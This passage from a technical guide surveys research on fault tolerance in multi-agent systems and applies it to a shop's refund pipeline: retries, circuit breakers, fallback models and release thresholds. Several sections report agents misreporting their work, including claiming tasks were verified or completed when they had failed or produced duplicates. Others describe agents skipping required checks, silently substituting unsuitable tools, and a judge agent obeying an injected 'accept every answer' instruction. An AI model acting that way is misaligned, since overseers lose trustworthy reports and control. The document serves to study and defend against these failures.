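| Contaminated speculation | Order of steps | The reply promises a reserved replacement kettle, but another step releases the reservation |
| Conflicting effects | Other parties | One run refunds the kettle while another sends a replacement |
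| Phantom compensation | Other parties | The shop withdraws its offer after the customer has thrown the kettle away |

Checking each call on its own would miss most of these faults. The test has to compare everything the run changed with what the shop intended.

Tools rarely supply the information needed to prevent such problems. MCP has fields for declaring whether a tool only reads data, can destroy data, can safely be called again, and interacts with outside systems. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on public servers and found that 26.0% declared none of these. One publisher that fills in all four fields accounts for 45.0% of the tools, and excluding it raises the share with no declaration to 47.2%. The researchers read the declarations without calling the tools, so some tools may be safer than their declarations indicate. Even a complete declaration doesn't provide an idempotency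 key or a way to look up an outcome. The shop should therefore check its payment provider's documentation and run its own test of the key.

### How an error passes from role to role

An action can be wrong because of a message that arrived several steps earlier. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes when one agent hands its work to another. The receiver can pass on an error, correct it, or replace its own correct answer with the sender's wrong one.

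*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) studied the last case at a single handoff. Agents moved toward the wrong answer they had received, even when they had enough evidence to correct it. So if the lookup agent sent 48.00, the refund agent might pay that amount even if it also had the order record with 84.00.

Errors also become harder to remove as they pass from one agent to the next. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) examined chains in which each agent receives only the previous agent's text, without its sources. The probability that a hallucination goes uncorrected rose from 24.6% to 89.3% along the chain. Checking the lookup agent's output is therefore likely to prevent more harm than checking the final reply.

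An operator may be able to find the weak roles by testing them one at a time. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu et al., 2026) measured how individual agents respond to errors in their input and used the results to predict how errors spread through a whole system. The predicted and observed rankings correlated at 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical prediction. The tests covered knowledge and reasoning tasks, so the method may work less well for agents that move money.

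### Lost, late and incomplete messages

A correct message can also get lost or damaged on the way. *When Messages Go Wrong* (October 2026) tested this in more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, such as web administration and software repair. Its taxonomy of 29 categories separates the cause in the network from what the receiving agent sees and from the consequence for the system. Causes and symptoms don't match one to one. For example, the same fixed delay appeared as a late message in 58.3% of runs and as a timeout in 41.7%.

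The researchers injected faults into requests for work, results from tools, and the handoff of finished evidence to the agent that checks it. In the web administration tasks, a simple chain of agents still succeeded in 35% to 76% of runs after losing a tool result, depending on the model, but it never succeeded after losing the evidence handoff. In the traces from one model, 110 runs had lost a tool result. Of these, 82 received the data again later, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 that never received it again all failed. The agents had finished calling tools by the time of the evidence handoff, so they had no later chance to get the data again.

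Whether anything in the system reacted to the fault depended mainly on the type of fault:

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
| Content changed | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered again | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or late | 0% |
| All failures with complete records | 20.7% |

In this study, "silent" means only that no component rejected the message or stopped the run, so a run could count as silent even if the last agent reported a failure. The scoring is also strict enough that, in one example, a run with the right final answer counted as a failure because required evidence was missing. The pattern still agrees with the research on silent ingestion, where agents accepted incomplete tool results as valid.

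Agents in a "flat" layout succeeded in 53.0% of faulted runs, while those in a chain or a hierarchy succeeded in about 3%. In the flat layout, the agent that makes the decision receives a second copy of the evidence directly from the agent that found it, and the injector left this copy intact. Five of the six faults in the main experiment hit the evidence handoff, where the copy helps. When messages were lost, the flat layout's advantage was about 66 percentage points at that stage and less than one point at earlier stages. The study is therefore good evidence for sending the deciding agent a second copy of the evidence, but not for flat layouts in general.

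Resending lost messages and discarding duplicates repaired 67.9% of 106 failures. Checking the evidence and refetching it if it was incomplete repaired the other 32.1%. Neither protection helped a chain of agents when the fault also affected the recovery messages. In the refund system, the coordinating program could give the reply writer the payment reference directly from the payment service, so that a damaged message from the refund agent would be easy to notice.

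### MAS-FIRE's 15 fault types

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of faults by rewriting agents' instructions, altering their outputs and redirecting their messages. It used three systems, each run with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes code in a fixed sequence of roles. Table-Critic answers questions about tables and has a judge that can send answers back. In Camel, two agents shop online together. The robustness score is the share of tasks a system still solves with faults, out of those it solved without them.

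| Category | Fault types | Robustness scores |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Unworkable plan, missing key information | MetaGPT as low as 44%, Table-Critic above 89% |
| Memory | Lost history, too much context | Camel about 67%, MetaGPT above 90% |
| Reasoning | Invented facts | MetaGPT 45% with GPT-5, 23% with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Action | Wrong tool, wrong argument, malformed argument | Mostly above 90% in MetaGPT and Table-Critic |
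| Configuration | Unclear role, blind trust | MetaGPT 0% to 32%, Table-Critic 6% to 91% |
| Instruction | Contradictory request, vague request | MetaGPT at most 14%, Table-Critic 17% to 41% |
| Communication | Message loops, floods, messages to the wrong agents | MetaGPT above 93% |

Jia and colleagues' communication faults repeat or misdirect messages without removing their content, and ordinary code in MetaGPT filters out the surplus. The high scores for these faults may therefore only seem to contradict *When Messages Go Wrong*.

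The blind trust fault added an instruction for Table-Critic's judge to accept every answer without checking, then inserted errors into the answers. GPT-5 mostly followed the instruction and still succeeded on only 6% of the tasks it had completed without the fault, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and still succeeded on 71%. Developers can create the same fault by telling the refund agent that the lookup agent's record is always right, so their prompts are worth checking for such instructions. Switching to a less obedient model is a poor fix because it might also ignore the shop's 30-day limit.

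Jia and colleagues conclude that designs with a feedback loop withstand faults better than linear ones. That is plausible, but each system ran a different kind of task, so the tasks may explain part of the difference.

### Whether architecture matters more than the model

*AgentChaos*, which Tan and colleagues released in August 2026, makes a stronger version of this claim. Its toolkit intercepts the web traffic between the agents and their model and changes the model's responses. It can replace a response with a server error, delay it, empty it, cut it to 30% of its length, garble its characters or put it in the wrong format. Each of these six faults can affect either text or tool calls, and can occur once, on every call, on 30% of calls at random, or on the first three calls. These 48 combinations, plus eight compound faults and nine tests of position, make 65 configurations.

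The table gives the average drop in the share of programming tasks solved on the HumanEval benchmark, in percentage points:

| Model | MapCoder (pipeline) | MAD (debate) | AutoGen (conversation) | EvoMAC (evolving team) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

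The drop reached 62 points when every call failed and 86 points with compound faults. Truncated responses did the most damage, and attempts to diagnose them from the agents' output succeeded only 4.3% of the time.

The published figures don't support the project website's claim that the systems rank identically with all four models, and that robustness therefore depends on the architecture and not on the model. Only the pipeline keeps the same rank, last, with every model. EvoMAC has the smallest drop with Claude but the second largest with each of the other models. Among the three systems other than the pipeline, changing the model moves the result by 5 to 6 points, about as much as changing the architecture does.

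IntelligentDDS, which published the code, also rebuilt all the systems on one Google framework. This makes the comparison of designs fairer, but it can't show how the original software would handle faults. The gap between frameworks in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* is hard to interpret because runs with one framework received 8.6 faults on average, while runs with another received only 1.8.

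Other studies found that the model or the fault had a larger effect. In *AgentCheck*, Gemini passed 96 of 120 tests under each of two agent designs, while the totals for different models ranged from 77 to 105. Agents passed about nine in ten tests with failed tool calls but only about half of those with bad data. In *OccuBench* (2026), nine leading models completed an average of 62.6% of professional tasks with explicit faults and 53.4% with implicit ones. The Carnegie Mellon study of fabrication also found that fault type explained slightly more of the variation than the model did.

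These results are compatible if architecture and model help with different faults. A second copy of the evidence, or a judge that can return an answer, gives the system another chance whatever model it uses. Noticing that a plausible table is incomplete depends more on the model and on whether the input contains any clue. When every call fails, these backups fail too, and *AgentChaos* found that the gap between architectures then disappears. The refund system is a pipeline, so a better model alone probably won't make it robust.

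### Checking the payment as well as the message

Agents' own reports are poor evidence that an action worked. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that had produced a duplicate. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed tasks from one agent system. Thirty-five ended with a final report, and in every report the agent said it had verified all the requirements.

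A test should therefore read the outside system directly. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) compares the final database with the one a correct run would leave. In *StateAct* (2026), a second agent checks the result whenever the first reports that its task is finished. The second agent sees the original task and the saved files or data, but not the first agent's account of its work, so a persuasive account can't mislead it.

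The final state can still hide a repeated action. In Xu's tests, writing the same ticket twice left the same text in the database, and only the record of individual operations revealed the second write. An order marked "refunded" looks the same after one payment or two. The shop's test should follow these steps:

1. Give the fake payment service its own log, which the agents can't change.
2. Run the same timeout with a payment that went through, one that never arrived, and one that arrives late.
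3. Wait until any late request has finished.
4. Count the payments and add up the amounts.
5. Compare the total with the customer's message, the outcome code and the shop's accounts.

Even a single correct payment may be luck. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and Zwer, 2026) found that on an airline benchmark, agents skipped checks that the rules required in 8% to 17% of runs with data-changing calls, although the final state was correct. The refund agent could likewise pay a valid refund without seeing the delivery date, and the omission would show only in the trace.

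## Fallback paths, alert thresholds and release decisions

When a component fails, the refund system needs a prepared response that neither loses money nor misleads the customer. Six responses cover most cases:

| Response | Trigger | What the customer reads | How it can fail | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with growing delays | A brief error, such as a timeout | Nothing at first, then a notice of the delay | Several layers of software retry at once | Use a tool that never answers, and count the calls |
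| Circuit breaker (calls stop after repeated errors) | Several failures in a row | The shop can't open orders at the moment | Wrong data with a success status doesn't trigger it | Break the tool, repair it, and check that calls stop and resume |
| Substitute model or tool | The usual one is down or refuses | The normal reply, with a label if another model wrote it | The substitute is less accurate or lacks the conversation | Run all of the role's tests on it |
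| Reduced service | The payment tool is down | The shop has saved the request but not yet paid | Nobody pays later | Restore the tool and check that every saved request finishes |
| Handoff to a person | A failed check, or no retries left | A person will reply, and by when | Too many cases arrive at once | Send a full day's requests to the staff |
| Full stop | A suspected duplicate payment | The shop has paused refunds | An action already under way continues | Stop the system during a slow fake payment |

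### Retries that multiply

Most retry schedules double the delay each time. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, waits 1, 2 and 4 seconds before its three retries and then returns the error to the agent. Developers usually add random variation, called jitter, so that many agents don't retry at the same moment. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes 100 agents that retried at the same fixed interval after a momentary server error. Together they hit the provider's rate limit on every retry, and 25% of the requests failed permanently.

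Retries multiply if several layers of software each have their own retry limit. With three attempts each in the provider's client library, the agent framework and the coordinating program, one lookup could cause 27 calls. Joshi (2026) reports a milder case in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, where a self-built desktop harness made three attempts in each of six rounds. Its waiting message also gave a ten-minute deadline, but the limit on rounds ended the run after about 260 seconds. The shop should let only one layer retry and set one deadline that runs from the first failure.

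A failed attempt can also mislead the next one if it stays in the agent's context. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that clearing the failed attempt reduces the number of attempts needed. However, Woo and colleagues found that removing the failed call made one model keep retrying errors that no retry could fix. Ordinary code should therefore count the attempts, whether or not the agent can see the failed ones.

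### Circuit breakers in a quiet shop

A circuit breaker has three states: normal, blocked, and probing, in which it tries the tool again. AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* gives an example in which the breaker blocks a tool after a 50% error rate over 60 seconds or five timeouts in a row, and probes it after 30 seconds.

Neither rule suits the refund system. The lookup agent makes about 2,000 calls a month, or 2.8 an hour, so a 60-second window rarely contains more than one call, and a single error would usually mean an error rate of 100%. *Why Retrying Fails* cites a 2026 Datadog survey in which 5% of model calls returned errors. If `get_order` failed that often, the first rule would block it about 100 times a month. The second rule is too slow, because five calls take nearly two hours to arrive.

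Three failures in a row would be a better trigger. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 5%, three in a row happen by chance about once every four months, while a real outage triggers the breaker after about an hour. The breaker should also count a record without an amount as a failure, or it will miss the faults that lead to the most fabrication. For `issue_refund`, the probe has to be a status request, because a test payment would send real money.

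### Reduced service, staff and a full stop

Reduced service is safest when ordinary code provides it. In *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026), when the model returned invalid output, the system recorded a fallback and composed the answer with deterministic code. The shop could likewise replace the reply writer with a fixed message saying it has saved the request but not yet sent the refund. A milder step is to check more outputs. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) suggests basing how often outputs are checked on how often past outputs were valid, so after a week with many invalid outputs, a person might approve every refund.

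AWS puts manual escalation at the end of its fallback chain but gives no data on how well it works. One weakness is capacity. If the order database fails, all of the shop's roughly 67 daily requests go to its staff. A two-day outage would produce about 133 cases, which is a week's work for a team that can handle 20 a day. Staff also need the trace, because an agent's summary might repeat the false claim that caused the handoff, and the original request date, so that time in the queue doesn't make a customer miss the 30-day limit.

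Stopping a run entirely is appropriate for harmful actions and when the run makes no progress. In *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026) propose detecting a stuck run by adding up its unresolved subtasks, pending approvals and active retries. The run counts as stuck if the total doesn't fall over a set number of steps. They have not yet published test results.

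Stopping the agent may not stop its actions. Joshi's harness reported that a command with a three-second limit had timed out, but the command kept running and took effect. To stop refunds reliably, the shop should withdraw the agent's permission at the payment service.

### Qualifying a substitute model

A substitute model has its own formatting errors and tendency to confabulate, so it has to pass the same schema and confabulation tests as the usual model, separately for each role. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, ran one document-reading agent on several models through the same gateway and found six compatibility failures, two of which produced no error. In one of these two, an output schema stopped a Qwen model from calling tools, as in Li and colleagues' study. The model still gave the right values but invented source text, so a check of the values alone would have passed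 it.

A larger model from the same family may be a poor fallback. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B was given 85 coding tasks that Llama-3.1-8B had failed, and it succeeded on only 14. The two models often invented the same names for software packages. The paper recommends a fallback from another family but doesn't test one.

The coordinating program should hold a list of permitted replacement tools, rather than letting agents choose substitutes themselves. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that silently replaced an unavailable tool with an unsuitable one.

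The substitute model also needs the conversation so far. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) switched providers 750 times. When they forwarded the whole conversation, the new model could use an earlier fact in 99.2% of cases. Their comparison system scored close to zero, but only because they deliberately set it up to forward just the last message. According to the paper, the popular gateway LiteLLM forwards the original request unchanged, which would normally include the history.

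Switching back to the usual model can cause problems too. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, found that a model tends to copy habits from the history it inherits. Qwen3.5-27B scored 23.7 on average after taking over the full history of a much weaker model, and 29.9 when given a summary of that history instead. Both scores were lower than when it handled every session itself. The shop should therefore also test switching back during a long customer conversation.

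### When Opus answered for Fable

In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that screened prompts for risky topics such as cybersecurity and biology. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's own apps sent flagged prompts to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, recorded the switch in a separate log event and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

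The effect on the scores depended on the subject. With Opus's answers included, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the testing company Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%. The same change lowered Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

A confabulation rate can mislead in the same way. Suppose the refund agent's usual model writes 92% of the outputs and confabulates in 0.5% of them, while a substitute writes the other 8% and confabulates in 10% of those. The combined rate is 0.92 × 0.5% + 0.08 × 10%, or about 1.3%. If the shop doesn't log which model responded to each call, it might rewrite instructions that were working well.

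When Claude switches models, Anthropic's apps now show a notice and label the response, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The classifiers that trigger a switch also check files and search results, so a customer's attachment could cause one. Other companies' software may show less. In *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a forum thread about the coding tool, a reply to a user said there was no separate indicator.

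Developers who use the API have to turn the fallback on. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes three details that matter for monitoring:

- The `model` field names the model that answered, and `usage.iterations` lists every attempt.
- After a switch, the API can send later turns straight to the substitute for about an hour. These turns have no fallback marker in their content, so a search for the marker would miss them.
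- Only a safety refusal triggers the fallback. Overloads and server errors come back as errors, so the shop needs its own substitute for an outage.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) evaluation tool, records both the requested model and the one that responded. By default, a refusal without a fallback usually scores zero, just like a failed task. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes a setting that treats the refusal as an error instead.

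### Degradation that routine tests missed

A model can also get worse without any switch to report. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three bugs in the systems that serve Claude:

| Start | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
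| 25 August | A wrong setting corrupted the choice of tokens | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
| 25 August | New code exposed a compiler bug | The most probable token sometimes disappeared |

Anthropic had run benchmarks and spot checks and released changes to small groups first. The company says its evaluations didn't capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Engineers had noticed more complaints online but couldn't connect them to a particular change, and privacy controls limited which conversations they could read.

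The routing bug would have been hard for a customer to detect. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, a test of 50 independent requests has only a one-in-three chance of including a misrouted one, and even that one might get a good answer. Routing was "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to reach the same wrong server, and some users had a much worse experience than you would expect from the average.

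Similar cases followed in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three product changes between 4 March and 16 April. One lowered the default reasoning effort, one had a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and one added an instruction to write less. Internal tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. Anthropic removed the instruction after a broader set of tests showed that it had lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%.

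After a change at their model host midway through the study, Ye and Lin's Qwen model stopped making valid calls to tools with large schemas, but it still worked with small ones. Every response had a success status, and a routine test with a simple tool would have passed.

When Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with added safeguards, the benchmark company Mercor tested it again under the same name. Its score for connecting software systems barely changed, from 61.33% to 59.33%, but its score for debugging from production data fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The shop should therefore rerun each role's tests daily on stored requests and again whenever the model's version changes.

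### Setting limits from the cost of an error

A release limit should reflect how much an error costs and how often the role could make one:

$$\text{highest acceptable error rate} = \frac{\text{acceptable monthly loss}}{\text{outputs per month} \times \text{average cost of an error}}$$

Suppose the shop accepts a loss of 100 euros a month from each role. It tests a new version on stored requests and counts outputs that pass the schema but have wrong or unsupported content. A role passes only if the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval for its rate of such outputs is below the limit.

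| Role | Outputs per month | Cost of an error | Limit | Errors in test | Upper end | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 2,000 | €1 | 5.0% | 8 of 400 | 3.9% | Yes |
| Planner | 2,000 | €2 | 2.5% | 3 of 400 | 2.2% | Yes |
| Record-lookup agent | 2,000 | €5 | 1.0% | 2 of 800 | 0.9% | Yes |
| Refund agent | 400 | €50 | 0.5% | 1 of 800 | 0.7% | No |
| Reply writer | 2,000 | €2.50 | 2.0% | 2 of 400 | 1.8% | Yes |

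The refund agent fails with errors in about 0.1% of outputs, even though the router passes with errors in 2%. The refund agent may well be good enough, but one error in 800 requests is too many to show that. With no errors, the upper end of its interval would have been 0.48% and it would have passed. The shop should fix the cause of the error and test again on 800 new requests. If it just added requests until the upper end fell below the limit, the interval would no longer have its stated 95% confidence. Meanwhile, it could release the other four roles with the old refund agent, after testing that combination.

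Schema failures need separate limits because the coordinating program stops them. If each failure that remains after a retry costs 5 euros in staff time, the same budget allows a failure rate of 1% for the four busy roles and 5% for the refund agent. The refund agent's schema limit is ten times its content limit because a wrong refund loses money, whereas a malformed one takes up only a few minutes of staff time.

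Average costs are a poor guide to rare disasters, such as a fault that pays every customer twice. Code should prevent these, for example by enforcing a daily cap at the payment service. The shop should also require a minimum share of safe failures in the fault tests and no harmful actions in 600 faulty runs, which by the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 0.5% on the true rate of harmful actions.

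A substitute model has to meet the same limits as the model it replaces. If it meets them as a router but not as a refund agent, refunds wait for a person to handle them during an outage.

### An alert for the refund agent

An alert rule has to distinguish a real decline from bad luck. The refund agent normally fails its schema on 1.5% of first attempts. Suppose the shop checks each block of 50 outputs, about four days' work, and sends an alert if at least four are invalid. With a true failure rate of $p$, the chance of an alert is

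$$P(X \ge 4) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{3}\binom{50}{i}p^i(1-p)^{50-i}$$

| True failure rate | Chance of an alert per block |
|---|---|
| 1.5% (normal) | 0.7% |
| 3% | 6% |
| 10% | 75% |

There are eight blocks in a month, so the rule gives a false alarm about once every 19 months. It usually detects a rise to 10% within a week, but would take about two months on average to detect a rise to 3%. An alert at three failures would detect these rises faster, but would give a false alarm about every three months.

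The normal rate is an estimate from 400 outputs, and the upper end of its interval is 3.2%. If that were the true rate, the four-failure rule would give a false alarm about every seven weeks. Checking the latest 50 outputs after each new output would also cause more false alarms than checking separate blocks. Some events, such as a confirmed duplicate payment, should trigger an alert immediately after a single occurrence.

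### Fixed or relative limits

A new router can pass a fixed error limit and still be worse than the previous one. For example, it passes with eight errors even if the previous router made only two on the same 400 requests. The strength of the evidence for a decline depends on whether the same requests failed both times. McNemar's test gives *p* = 0.03 if the eight errors include both old ones, and *p* = 0.11 if they include neither.

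A limit relative to the previous version would flag such changes but would let small increases in errors accumulate. If the refund agent starts with an error rate of 0.1% and each release may add 0.2 percentage points, the rate could reach 1.1% after five releases, more than twice the fixed limit.

It is better to compare against a fixed reference. Moonshot AI uses its official service as the reference when it checks whether other companies serve its open-weight Kimi models correctly. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes tests of when a model calls a tool and whether the arguments fit the schema. The evaluation tool EvalScope gives a rough threshold for the first test, a similarity of at least 0.73 to the official service. The reference for schema errors is stricter, since vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that the official service made thousands of tool calls without one.

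For the refund system, the fixed limit should decide whether a version can go live, because that limit is based on what errors cost. A significant decline from the reference version should lead to a review, even if the new version is within the limit.

### How the AWS guidance compares with the evidence

AWS recommends injecting faults into every agent's workflow, turning past incidents into regression tests, and blocking any release whose failure handling gets worse. The evidence supports the first two recommendations well. Fault-injection experiments found behaviour that tests without faults can't reveal, and Wu's bugs kept returning when the only response was a single fix.

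The mandatory gate has to account for agents varying from run to run. If a good version passes each of 100 independent scenarios 99% of the time, a gate that requires every scenario to pass would block it 63% of the time. Setting error limits with intervals, as in the release table, avoids this. AWS also suggests expanding the scenarios every quarter, which is slow given that one provider made three harmful changes in six weeks.

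AWS calls automatic cutoffs the most effective single control against cascading failures but offers no measurements. Cutoffs probably help with outages, but not with truncated records that arrive with a success status.

Amazon's older advice also conflicts with the fallback chains that AWS recommends for agents. *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (2019) explains why the company almost never uses fallbacks. It warns that bugs in fallback code can stay hidden for years because the code rarely runs, and by then the engineers who wrote it have forgotten how it works. The shop can reduce this risk by using its fallbacks regularly. It could send 2% of ordinary messages through the substitute router every day, and replay refund requests through the substitute refund agent in the sandbox.
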